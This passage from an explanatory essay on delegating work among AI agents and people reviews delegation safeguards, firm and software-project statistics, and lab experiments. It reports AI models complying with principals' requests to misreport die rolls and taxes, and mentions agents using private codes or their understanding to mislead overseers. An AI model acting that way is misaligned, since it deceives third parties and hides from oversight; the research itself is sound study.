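One objection to dividing work among AI agents is that an orchestrator that sees everything and commands everyone would bring back the single powerful agent the design was meant to avoid. One proposed remedy is to give orchestrators narrow mandates to assign tasks under published rules, and to have several of them check each other. This helps, but someone still has to know enough about the whole to decide whether the pieces fit. If that is a person, the team can grow only as large as that person can supervise.

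Another objection is that a team may behave in ways nobody could predict from its members. Hyland and colleagues reply that people can read the messages agents send each other but struggle to interpret the numbers inside a large model. This reply holds only if the messages mean what they appear to mean, and Hyland and colleagues list private codes between agents as an open problem. They also concede that agents with harmless abilities can be harmful in combination, which experiments with AI teams have begun to test.

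Having several agents check or back each other up helps much less if they fail together, as copies of one model may. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge this problem and list shared training data and shared tools among its causes. They argue for a programme of research and report no experiment comparing bounded teams with single agents.

The disagreement is partly about whether error or concealment is the greater risk. An agent with narrow knowledge has little opportunity to deceive, but it also can't notice that a requirement of the whole has been left out. A stair builder who has never seen the plan of the house won't object that the stairs block the front door. An agent that understands the purpose of the house could object, but it could also use that understanding to mislead. A principal can often get some of both advantages by repeating the constraints in every brief while limiting each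 agent's data and tools. The stair builder can be told to keep the front door clear without being shown the whole plan, but this works only for constraints that the principal remembers to write down.

There is no general theory of how much of the whole goal a part should carry. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical account of agents made of other agents, such as a firm and its departments, and of conflicts between the levels. He compares current knowledge to what people understood about cooperation and conflict before game theory.

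### What a delegation should state

Without such a theory, designers can still specify the terms on which one agent hands work to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes terms for both people and AI agents. It defines delegation as splitting up a task and also transferring authority and responsibility, with clear roles, limits and intentions, and some basis for trust between the parties.

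Authority should be explicit, and an agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. For example, an analyst agent with read access to hospital records might allow a charting agent to read only monthly totals. If an outsider then took control of the charting agent, patients' names would still be safe. Tomašev and colleagues would also limit which permissions an agent may grant at all, since an agent can be good at its job but a poor judge of other agents. If an agent starts to behave suspiciously, the system should immediately withdraw its permissions and any it has passed on.

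The results of delegated work should be checkable. In what Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition, a principal may delegate a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complicated to verify, the principal divides the task further until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. This addresses the orchestrator's difficulty in judging work it has not followed. But dividing the task further also creates more briefs that might omit a constraint, so someone still has to validate the finished whole.

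Tomašev and colleagues see a related danger in what organisation theorists call the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. An AI agent's zone may include everything that its safety training does not forbid. In a long chain of such agents, a small misunderstanding at the top reaches the bottom because each agent passes it on. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and to question it or ask a person. Agents need some knowledge of the context to do this, so the proposal requires delegates to have more information than Parnas's modules have.

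Responsibility should be traceable. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, then B must check C's work and send A a signed statement of the result. A checks B's own work and whether B checked C's properly. B answers to A for all the work, including C's. At certain points in a long chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a person to renew its authority. Tomašev and colleagues call these points liability firebreaks.

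A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. B may have approved bad work through carelessness or because it shares C's aims, like the supervisors in Tirole's models. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent party should certify B's checking methods, and that agents should put down a deposit that they lose if their work fails. The deposit presumably matters more to the agent's owner than to the agent.

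All these safeguards take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues therefore exempt short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, which an agent should simply carry out. They also warn against asking people to approve too many steps, because people who receive constant requests start approving them without reading them.

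## Statistical studies of firms and software projects

The terms that Tomašev and colleagues propose, like Parnas's rules for modules, are advice on how to divide work. Economists and software engineers have searched records of payrolls, revenues and defects for the effects of dividing it. Organisations keep these records for other purposes, so researchers have to infer much of what matters here, including how much each person knows.

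### What a hierarchy adds in a law office

In an American law firm, partners own the business and associates are lawyers who work for them on a salary. Partners can leave the routine parts of a case to associates and handle the difficult points themselves, much as in Garicano's model. Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated how much this arrangement adds to output. They used the 1992 census of American service industries, which recorded law offices' revenue, their numbers of partners and associates, and what the associates earned. Their main sample was 9,283 offices. The census did not cover partners' earnings, so they estimated these by subtracting salaries and estimated overheads from revenue.

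Pay in these offices fits the theory fairly well. According to Garicano and Hubbard's 2008 draft of the paper, an office with twice as many associates per partner as a similar office paid its partners 34 per cent more on average, and its associates 11 per cent more. In the theory, the associates earn more because a partner with many associates can't help each of them often, and so needs associates who can solve more problems by themselves. Partners with few associates also earned more than associates in offices with many per partner, which would be surprising if equally skilled people worked together, as in Kremer's theory.

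To estimate the gain, Garicano and Hubbard assumed that a partner with n associates produces

v·(n + 1)^s

where v is what the partner would produce alone. The associates' own skill is missing from the formula because they can pass anything difficult to the partner. It affects only how many associates the partner can have. The exponent s is between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the more time the team loses to coordination.

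Nobody can observe s directly, but it can be estimated from hiring decisions. If partners hire associates until one more would cost as much as he or she brings in, the formula implies that the last associate costs s times the average revenue per lawyer. For example, if the average is 100 and the last associate costs 70, s is 0.7. Garicano and Hubbard estimated s at 0.71 for general practitioners. At that value, a partner and one associate have the productive time of 2^0.71, or about 1.64, people, so they lose 18 per cent of their time by working together.

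Suppose the partner would produce 100 alone and the associate 40. Together they produce 164 instead of 140. If the associate could produce 64 alone, the hierarchy would add nothing. The estimate of s ranged from about 0.50 for lawyers who sue over negligence to about 0.87 for specialists in corporate law.

Garicano and Hubbard then calculated what each office would earn if every lawyer took a representative share of its work and nobody helped anyone else. Actual revenue averaged $227,000 per lawyer. Without help it would have been at most $175,000, so hierarchy raised output by at least 30 per cent. If coordination had cost nothing, revenue would have been about $280,000, so the offices achieved about half of the possible gain.

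The gain is given as "at least" because some of the assumptions are cautious. One is that associates would produce as much working alone as they earned in salary, although they presumably took the job because it paid better. Garicano and Hubbard also probably underestimated how much more partners must pay to attract better associates. When they multiplied this extra pay by ten, the gain rose only to 40 per cent.

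However, the 30 per cent comes from fitting a model, not from observing the same offices with and without hierarchy. The estimate depends on partners hiring for the reasons the model assumes. The 2008 draft acknowledges that if hierarchy were banned, clients would search harder for the right lawyer, which would offset some of the loss. It also notes that s may be low partly because partners must spend time finding clients, and that the model leaves out most incentive problems.

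These figures also measure output by revenue. A contract with an unnoticed mistake earns the same fee as a correct one, and a lawyer who billed for hours never worked would raise measured output. The 30 per cent is therefore the gain before subtracting most of the harm from unnoticed errors and concealment.

In *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* (2004), Garicano and Hubbard found that lawyers in larger markets specialise more narrowly and that there are more associates per partner. This supports Smith's view that the size of the market limits the division of labour, though coordination costs may limit it too.

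### Firms that add a layer of managers

Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, tested the prediction that a growing firm that adds a layer of management will employ less knowledgeable people in the layers below. By the same theory, a firm that grows without adding a layer needs people who know more. If wages measure knowledge, average wages in the existing layers should fall when a firm adds a layer and rise when it grows without adding one.

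Caliendo and colleagues had records of most French manufacturers from 2002 to 2007. They sorted employees by occupation into at most four layers: salaried owners, senior managers, supervisors, and a bottom layer of clerks and blue-collar workers. Wages in every layer changed as the theory predicts, however many layers the firm had. The pattern reversed when firms shrank.

Caliendo and colleagues found that the whole range of wages shifted down, so promotions could explain only part of the fall in average wages. Promoting the best-paid clerk to supervisor lowers the average wage of the remaining clerks even though nobody knows less, but it mainly removes wages at the top of the range. These firms changed the mix of people in each layer, mostly by hiring less experienced workers, and did not cut anyone's pay. Firms that grew without adding a layer instead hired people with more years of education,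 especially at the bottom.

The result is hard to attribute to something all growing firms share, such as having more money to spend on staff, because wages moved in opposite directions in the two cases. But Caliendo and colleagues say they did not design the study to measure the effects of reorganisation. A firm may add a manager because it has already hired inexperienced people who need one.

The saving on wages is also easier to see than any loss, because payroll records show wages but not mistakes. A less experienced clerk may cost less and pass the same difficult orders to the new manager, but fail to notice that an ordinary-looking order is wrong.

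### Technology that moves decisions up or down

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) argues that researchers should distinguish between two kinds of computing. Technology that makes answers easier to find should move decisions down a hierarchy, while technology that makes it easier to ask others should move them up. Nurses, for example, can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because they can look up more of what they need to know. Ambassadors once had to decide matters of war and peace alone because a message home took too long, but easier communication has left them with few major decisions.

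Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. Their survey covered how far plant managers could decide on investment, hiring, new products and marketing without head office, and how far workers could choose their own tasks and pace. They combined the answers with data on each firm's software.

Plant managers had more autonomy where the firm used enterprise resource planning, software that combines information on orders, stocks, finance and staff. Workers had more autonomy where they used computers to design and make products. Internal computer networks, which make communication easier, were associated with less autonomy for both groups. Counting only computers could hide these effects, because they would partly cancel out.

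A firm that already trusts its plant managers with decisions may buy them better software, in which case the software did not cause their autonomy. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for influences on the choice of technology that should not affect autonomy in any other way. One was a plant's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the first major seller of planning software started, since new technology tends to spread outward from where it began. Another was regulation that makes telecommunications more expensive in some countries, which should matter most in industries that rely heavily on internal networks. The results were stronger when they used these influences.

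This makes a causal effect more plausible, but it assumes that distance from Walldorf affects autonomy only through software. Plants near Walldorf may also share management customs unrelated to the software. A plant manager with more autonomy does not necessarily make better decisions.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg see signs of the same process in American wages. If experts can answer more questions from more people, they should earn more, while differences in knowledge among those who ask should matter less. From the late 1980s, the gap between high and middle earners widened, while the gap between middle and low earners narrowed slightly. Other economists attribute this to computers and foreign workers taking over routine tasks, which middle earners often did. Both explanations could be true, so the wage figures are weaker evidence for the theory than the survey of plants.

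### Specialists on GitHub

Programmers often divide work by subject, with one person working on what users see and another on the database, whereas the lawyers in Garicano and Hubbard's model divide it by difficulty. In *How does the Division of Labor Affect Team Productivity?*, Liu (2025) studied division by subject in 64,400 teams on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. The data run from 2017 to 2023 and include about 35 million files, which Liu sorted into ten types of task based on their names. Liu then placed each team on a scale from everybody sharing every type of task equally to each person doing only one type.

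More specialised teams did worse on most measures. A team one standard deviation higher on the scale (a typical difference between teams) wrote 24 per cent fewer lines of code and took about a day longer to resolve users' problems. Its users' appreciation, which Liu treats as a measure of quality, was 2 per cent lower. But it accepted a slightly larger share of the code its members submitted, which Liu reads as a sign of greater skill at particular tasks.

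Managers may divide work differently in teams that are already struggling, so Liu also compared teams that adopted a GitHub feature for assigning tasks automatically with similar teams that did not. The feature spreads tasks more evenly, and the teams that adopted it became less specialised. They wrote 21 per cent more code, quality rose by 4 per cent and communication rose by 13 per cent. Liu concludes that specialists learn too little from each other in work that involves solving new problems.

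This conclusion calls for caution because more lines of code are not always better, and a team may adopt automatic assignment just when it is about to expand. Liu's scale also counts people who review or comment on a file, not only those who write it. A team whose members often check work outside their own subject therefore appears less specialised, even if each of them writes only one kind of code, so part of the benefit may come from wider checking. Teams accepted a smaller share of submitted code after adopting the feature, which could mean that non-specialists wrote worse code or that new reviewers found more faults in it.

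Even if the result is correct, it does not contradict the estimate for law offices, because an associate who passes a difficult question to a partner in the same field gets help from someone who understands the whole case, whereas a database specialist and a screen designer may know nothing that would help each other.

Loken, Silliman and Willen (2026), in *Within firm specialization*, planned to ask workers about this trade-off. Each worker would read a randomly assigned description of a workplace where colleagues' tasks overlap a good deal or one where they overlap less, then answer questions about productivity, coordination, learning and social ties. Because the assignment is random, a systematic difference in the answers must come from the descriptions, though the answers are beliefs about specialised jobs rather than measurements of them.

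### Conway's law and the mirroring hypothesis

In 1968 Melvin Conway proposed that organisations can only design systems that copy their own lines of communication, an idea that became known as Conway's law. If three teams write Parnas's index program, for example, it will probably have three main modules, whether or not three is the best number. This is because two modules work together only if the people writing them agree on an interface, and people do this most easily with colleagues they already talk to.

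The mirroring hypothesis predicts that links between people, such as belonging to one team or working in one building, will match the links between the parts they build. Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of it in 2016. Studies of single firms and of whole industries mostly supported the hypothesis, but many open collaborative projects did not fit it. In open-source software, people who have never met and have different employers often work on closely connected code. They can do so partly because everyone can see the current code and each change to it, which replaces some of the conversation they would otherwise need.

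Colfer and Baldwin also found firms that mirror only partly. For example, a carmaker might buy all its brakes from a supplier but still employ engineers who understand brakes. Employing them duplicates some of the supplier's knowledge, but they can judge the supplier's work and notice when a change to the car requires a change to the brakes.

A match between teams and modules does not show which came first, because managers may draw team boundaries to suit a design they have already chosen, as Parnas would advise. A match also does not show that the design is good. If a firm's lines of communication suit last year's product, its engineers may have trouble noticing that the next one should be divided differently.

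### Who worked on Windows Vista

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested whether the structure of the organisation that writes software predicts the software's failures. They studied Windows Vista, a Microsoft operating system with more than 50 million lines of code written by several thousand engineers. They recorded which of its 3,404 binaries (separately built program files) failed in customers' hands during the first six months after release.

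Nagappan and colleagues described the organisation behind each binary with eight measures. Some are counts of the engineers who had edited it, of those who had since left the company, and of the edits they all made. The others measure how concentrated the work was. In one of their examples, 32 engineers make 250 edits to a binary, and 190 of those edits come from one middle manager's group. That is 76 per cent, just above the 75 per cent they require to treat the manager as the binary's owner. If the work had been more scattered, the owner would have been somebody further up the hierarchy who knew less about the code.

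The number of engineers matters because the number of pairs who might need to talk grows faster. Among 32 engineers there are 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 such pairs. Experience was also limited. A binary that Microsoft had carried over from an earlier version of Windows had 31 engineers on average, and only two of them had worked on it for Windows Server 2003.

Nagappan and colleagues used the measures to predict which binaries were prone to failure, and compared these predictions with those from five sets of measures of the code and its testing. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that really were prone to failure. Recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the prediction flagged.

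| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of changes to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Links to other code | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests had run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

For every 100 failure-prone binaries, the organisational measures would flag 84, along with 13 false alarms. The number of bugs found before release would flag 63, with 22 false alarms. Nagappan and colleagues also fitted the organisational prediction to a random two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. Over 50 trials, precision averaged 87 per cent and recall 84 per cent, so the prediction's accuracy was not just the result of fitting chance patterns in the data.

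The comparison between organisation and code is less clean than it looks in the table. The number of edits is one of the eight organisational measures, but it is also one of the measures of change, which came closest to matching them. Every trial also used binaries from one company's product in one period. Predicting failures in the next version of Windows from those in Vista would have been a harder test, and closer to what a manager needs.

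The prediction is still useful, whatever explains it. O'Reilly's *Organizational Complexity Within Microsoft* points out that defects found only after release are the most expensive. A manager who knows that forty people from four departments have edited a file has a reason to test it more thoroughly, even without understanding the code.

These measures will need new definitions where AI agents write much of the code. Nagappan and colleagues count departed engineers because those engineers take their knowledge of the design with them. An AI agent that starts each task with an empty context window is like an engineer who leaves after every edit, unless something records its reasons and the next agent reads them. Counting all copies of a model as one engineer would make a file appear to have a single, experienced author, while counting each session separately would make it appear to have too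 many, although the copies have the same training and much the same habits. Liu avoided the problem by leaving out machine accounts. A study of AI-written code would have to record what each agent could read when it made a change, and which person, if any, was responsible for the result.

### When firms choose their own structure

Managers put more people on difficult components, and difficult components fail more often anyway, so the Vista study does not show that having fewer engineers per file would reduce failures. Suppose a product has 100 difficult files with 40 engineers each and 100 simple files with 10 each, and that 60 of the difficult files and 10 of the simple ones fail. Flagging every file with more than 25 engineers would catch 60 of the 70 failures. Yet taking 30 engineers off each difficult file might leave the failure rate unchanged, or raise it if the work needed all 40.

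Comparing files of equal difficulty would help, but measures of complexity capture only some of what makes a file difficult. The studies of firms have the same problem. Law partners who are good at supervising probably hire more associates, so the offices with the most associates may succeed partly because their partners are better supervisors. An average office that copied their structure might not do as well.

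Researchers can sometimes avoid this by deciding who works in which way. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes an experiment in which researchers rotated supermarket cashiers between their usual job, which was to scan goods and collect payment, and a different job design. Cashiers in the usual job took longer to collect payment when they scanned faster. The experiment supported the idea that automating one task lets workers put more effort into the other and get more done, without having to coordinate with a colleague. Because the same cashiers worked under both designs, differences in their ability can't explain the result. However, few employers can measure legal advice or software design the way a shop can count the goods scanned each minute.

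Concealment is harder still to study from records, because successful concealment leaves no record. Suppose one firm has ten false reports in a year and discovers eight of them, while another has twenty and discovers two. In the records, the first firm has four times as many false reports as the second, although it really has half as many. If the second firm also divides its work more finely, so that fewer colleagues can recognise a false report, a statistical study would find that specialisation makes people more honest. More firms and more years of data would only make that wrong answer look more certain. To correct it, a researcher needs evidence of what really happened from outside the firm's own records, which is much easier to get in a laboratory.

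## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory, researchers decide what each person knows, and they can see the dice, the cards or the right answer for themselves.

### Facts that only one person knows

Psychologists call a choice a hidden profile if a group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members separately know. Stasser and Titus studied such a choice in a mock political caucus (*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, 1985). Members of each group read incomplete descriptions of the candidates and then discussed the candidates. The missing information made the best candidate look worse than the others.

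Suppose three of the charity's trustees are choosing between two applicants for the manager's job. Applicant A has six strengths and applicant B has three. All the trustees know B's three strengths, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Each trustee therefore starts out preferring B, by three strengths to two, although together they know enough to prefer A, by six to three.

Stasser and Titus argued that discussion often fails to correct this, partly because groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows. If each person has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a strength that all three trustees know has a 78 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.6^3), while one that only a single trustee knows has a 40 per cent chance. In a group of six, the first figure would be 95 per cent and the second would still be 40.

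People also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already favour. If this halves the chance that a trustee mentions one of A's strengths, each trustee on average hears only about 0.8 of the four they didn't know, and ends the meeting counting 2.8 strengths for A and three for B.

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups whose members each had part of the information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had everything. Groups did better when they brought up more of the unshared information. In *Information pooling* (1998), Winquist and Larson had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the half of the information everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality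 of their decisions.

Nobody in these groups needs to lie or get a fact wrong, so checking each member's work would not reveal a problem. Agreement is not reassuring either, because the three trustees already agree on B before any discussion.

Two experiments found ways to help groups pool what their members know. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and met to discuss it. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, and others believed they did not. When the crucial clues were scattered among members, groups that thought the case could be solved did better, presumably because they kept looking for the missing clues. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, appointing someone to argue against the favoured option also improved decisions, but it caused more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry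 out.

*The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests a social reason why people in groups often leave out what only they know. People rate each other as more capable when they talk about things the others already know. Experts and leaders have less need to impress, so they bring up more of what only they know. A group may therefore do better if everyone knows at the start who is the expert on what.

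Experimenters choose the shared facts so that they point to the wrong answer. In most ordinary decisions, the shared facts probably point the same way as the unshared ones, so the figure of eight does not measure how often real teams go wrong.

### Finding the right division of labour

Garicano's model shows when a group should have a manager who knows the rarer answers. Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021), in *Division of Labor and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, tested whether real groups can discover this for themselves. They put 168 students in Frankfurt into groups of three, which stayed together for 20 rounds and could not talk. In each round, every member chose whether to be a worker or a manager and whether to learn to solve "orange" or "silver" problems. Each worker then faced 100 problems. A solved problem earned 10 points, and the group lost 25 points for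 each worker who asked for help.

In half of the groups, 55 of each worker's problems were orange and 45 were silver. Three workers who all learned orange would earn 3 × 55 × 10 = 1,650 points. Two such workers and a manager who had learned silver would solve all 200 of their problems and earn 2,000 − 50 = 1,950, which is 18 per cent more, even though the manager produces nothing directly. In the other half of the groups, 75 of each worker's problems were orange, so three workers would earn 2,250 and would do better without a manager.

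In the first round, 93 per cent of groups failed to form either arrangement. By the last round, 64 per cent of the groups that needed a manager had adopted the best arrangement, compared with 71 per cent of the groups that did not need one. Becker and Murphy's account of coordination costs gives reason to expect that the more specialised arrangement would be harder to reach, but this gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

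Some groups settled on the wrong arrangement, and more than half of their members described the result as efficient in written comments afterwards. Two of these groups kept a manager they did not need, although the manager could have raised everyone's earnings by becoming a worker. Choosing correctly was worth €1.50 to each member in the one round that counted for payment, so they had some reason to work it out.

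The experiment shows that most groups can find the gains from specialising without a boss to assign roles. It does not measure the losses from error and concealment, because the workers always knew which problems they had failed to solve, and equal pay gave nobody a reason to hide a failure.

### Letting someone else be selfish

People also delegate for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired a delegate to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when delegates decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

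A principal in this position can get a selfish decision without asking for one, by hiring a delegate who seems likely to make it. A delegate who wants to be hired again has a reason to do so. The principal can feel less responsible because someone else divided the money, and the delegate can think of it as following orders.

However, delegation does not always make the outcome more selfish. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), principals could choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave recipients less than the delegates did. Perhaps the most selfish principals kept the decision to make sure they got the money. If so, the difference between delegated and undelegated decisions partly reflects who chose to delegate.

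Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, examined whom people punish for an unfair decision. They put students in Zurich into groups of four: a principal, a possible delegate and two receivers. The principal could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9, give the delegate 9 and give each receiver 1. The principal could also pass the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. A randomly chosen receiver could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the others. A point was worth 3 Swiss francs, then about $2.40. Each group in the main version played once.

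When a delegate chose the unfair split, receivers punished the delegate and hardly punished the principal, who had gained just as much. Principals seem to have expected this, since they delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it was not.

In the main version, which had 144 participants, 40 per cent of the delegates chose the unfair split. A principal who delegated could therefore expect 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6 points before any punishment, compared with 9 for choosing the unfair split directly. Bartling and Fischbacher found that delegating was nevertheless the most profitable choice, so punishment must have taken more than 2.4 points on average from principals who chose the unfair split themselves.

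Principals could shift some blame onto a die, though less than onto a person. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman in which people could take money from an intermediary, leaving the intermediary with none to share with a recipient. Observers punished these people less than those who kept the same amount directly, although the intermediary had no choice. Outside the laboratory, the McShane Group supplied temporary executives to troubled firms. It advertised that these executives could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent managers would start with a clean reputation.

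If blame stays with the delegate, a principal has less reason to find out what the delegate is doing. People may not hold the right party responsible on their own, so Tomašev and colleagues' proposal that each AI agent answer for everything it passes on needs written rules.

### Reluctance to give up control

The chance to avoid blame makes delegation more attractive, but many people dislike giving up control. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model of authority into a card game. Their 504 participants were mostly students in Zurich. In the main versions, participants earned about $35 on average for an hour.

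Each pair consisted of a principal and a subordinate, who saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the principal, another was best for the subordinate, and the rest paid nothing. The principal started with the right to choose a card but could give it to the subordinate. Players could then pay for a chance to see all the cards, and paying more improved that chance. Whoever had the right to choose then heard the other player's recommendation and picked a card.

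In one version, the principal earned 40 points from their own best card and 35 from the subordinate's. The principal therefore lost little by giving up the choice, and a subordinate who had the choice would search harder. If both players searched as much as the model predicts, the principal would earn 25.6 points by delegating and 23.3 by keeping control. Principals should therefore always have delegated, but they delegated only 43 per cent of the time. Those who delegated earned 26.6 points on average, and those who kept control earned 18.4.

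Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they thought the subordinate would search with and without the right to choose. Judging by these estimates, 92 per cent of the decisions to keep control in this version lowered the principal's expected earnings, so the expectation that subordinates would be lazy does not explain why principals kept control. Lack of practice was not the main reason either. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, principals delegated only 57 per cent of the time in the second half.

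People seem reluctant to delegate partly because they hate being overruled. Some principals delegated, found their best card and then watched the subordinate pick a different one. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had not found their card, although both groups earned the same from the subordinate's choice. Principals also delegated more in a version where they could never find the cards after delegating, and so could not be overruled.

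Control also affected how hard people worked. Players with the right to choose searched more than was profitable. Some 30 to 50 per cent of subordinates, depending on the version of the experiment, did not search at all. Yet a little searching cost almost nothing and was nearly always worthwhile. A manager who keeps every decision may therefore have fewer people looking for problems than the standard model predicts.

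### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied what people ask a machine to do for them. In the first experiment, 597 Americans recruited online saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and received one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

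Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". They could choose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. Or they could set a dial with seven positions, from "maximise accuracy" to "maximise profit".

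| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those offered a program used it, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

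Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicit the instructions are. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has plainly told a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program. Even writing rules lowered honesty, which the researchers had not expected.

The figure for the dial needs care because only one of its seven positions counts as honest. A person who set it at random would have appeared honest 14 per cent of the time, and turning it by even one notch counts as partial cheating. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls, which does not depend on how they separate honesty from cheating.

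In a third experiment, 390 principals wrote instructions in ordinary language, one for a person and one for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for a person and those written for an AI. Another 975 people then carried out the instructions, as did OpenAI's model GPT-4. The human delegates could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

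People and the model nearly always complied with requests for honesty. When the principal wanted a six reported every time, about 40 per cent of human delegates complied fully, compared with about 95 per cent for AI models. Three newer models that Köbis and colleagues tested also mostly complied.

They repeated the test with a tax return. Principals earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, with 35 per cent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. When a principal wanted to declare nothing, 26 per cent of human delegates and 61 per cent of AI responses did as asked. People were no more likely than the models to be fully honest, as 35 per cent of each declared everything. But 39 per cent of people reduced the fraud by declaring part of the income, compared with only 4 per cent of AI responses.

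An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the principal's message, reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. This supports repeating a constraint in specific words in every brief. But a principal who wants to cheat will not add the ban, so an employer or the system itself would have to add it.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the compliance rates may not hold for current models. The honesty rates in the table don't depend on these models, because the first two experiments used simple programs.

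These experiments concern a delegate who helps the principal deceive someone else. This matters in a chain of delegation, where the person in the middle is both a principal and a delegate. The charity's manager might tell an analyst to make the results look as strong as possible. A human analyst might refuse or comply only partly, which gives the trustees some protection that they may not know they have. An AI model that complied as readily as those in the experiments would remove most of that protection.

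### Small stakes and short relationships

A participant could gain only 25 cents by lying about all ten rolls. That may be too little to tempt someone who would falsify a report to save a job, or so little that lying seems harmless. However, Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which cheating on the task predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, which is some evidence that it measures more than a willingness to take small sums. In the tax experiment, lying also harmed a charity, since each undeclared dollar cost the Red Cross 35 cents.

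Repeating an experiment with the same people can show whether a result is just a first reaction. Bartling and Fischbacher had 96 people play their game ten times, with new partners each round. Receivers did not learn to blame the principal, and principals delegated more as the rounds went on. Principals in Fehr and colleagues' experiment also met a new partner each round. Changing partners lets researchers test whether people learn the game, but not what happens when they come to know each other.

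How well people know each other can change how they share information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit. When members had different clues, groups of acquaintances did better than strangers, as did groups of two acquaintances and a stranger. Strangers tended to add up their separate opinions, while acquaintances pooled what they knew.

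Colleagues who have worked together for years may therefore lose fewer facts than the hidden-profile experiments suggest. They may also be more willing to cover for each other, as Tirole expected of supervisors and delegates in long relationships. People who spend an hour with a succession of strangers have little chance to build such loyalty, so these experiments may understate how much real teams hide.

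## Experiments with teams of AI agents: accuracy and cost

A researcher can fill several kinds of team with copies of the same AI model, so differences between the members can't explain the results.

### When a team beats a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Each team had three agents, plus an orchestrator in the centralised and hybrid teams. Independent agents attempt the task separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, the orchestrator assigns the work, reads the results and can ask for more. Agents in a decentralised team debate as equals. In a hybrid team, the agents work under an orchestrator but also message each other.

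The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The table lists three of the five arrangements and the average share of tasks each one solved.

| Kind of task | Single agent | Independent agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks such as email and calendars | 63% | 56% | 62% |
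| Research on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Running commands on a computer | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Debating agents did best on the office tasks, at 66 per cent, and on web research, at 35 per cent. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because the parts of the work are only weakly linked, in Simon's sense. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third works out the effect on its business. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another and often stops too early. Minecraft tasks, by contrast, are short chains in which each step depends on the one before. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into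 place and finished. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

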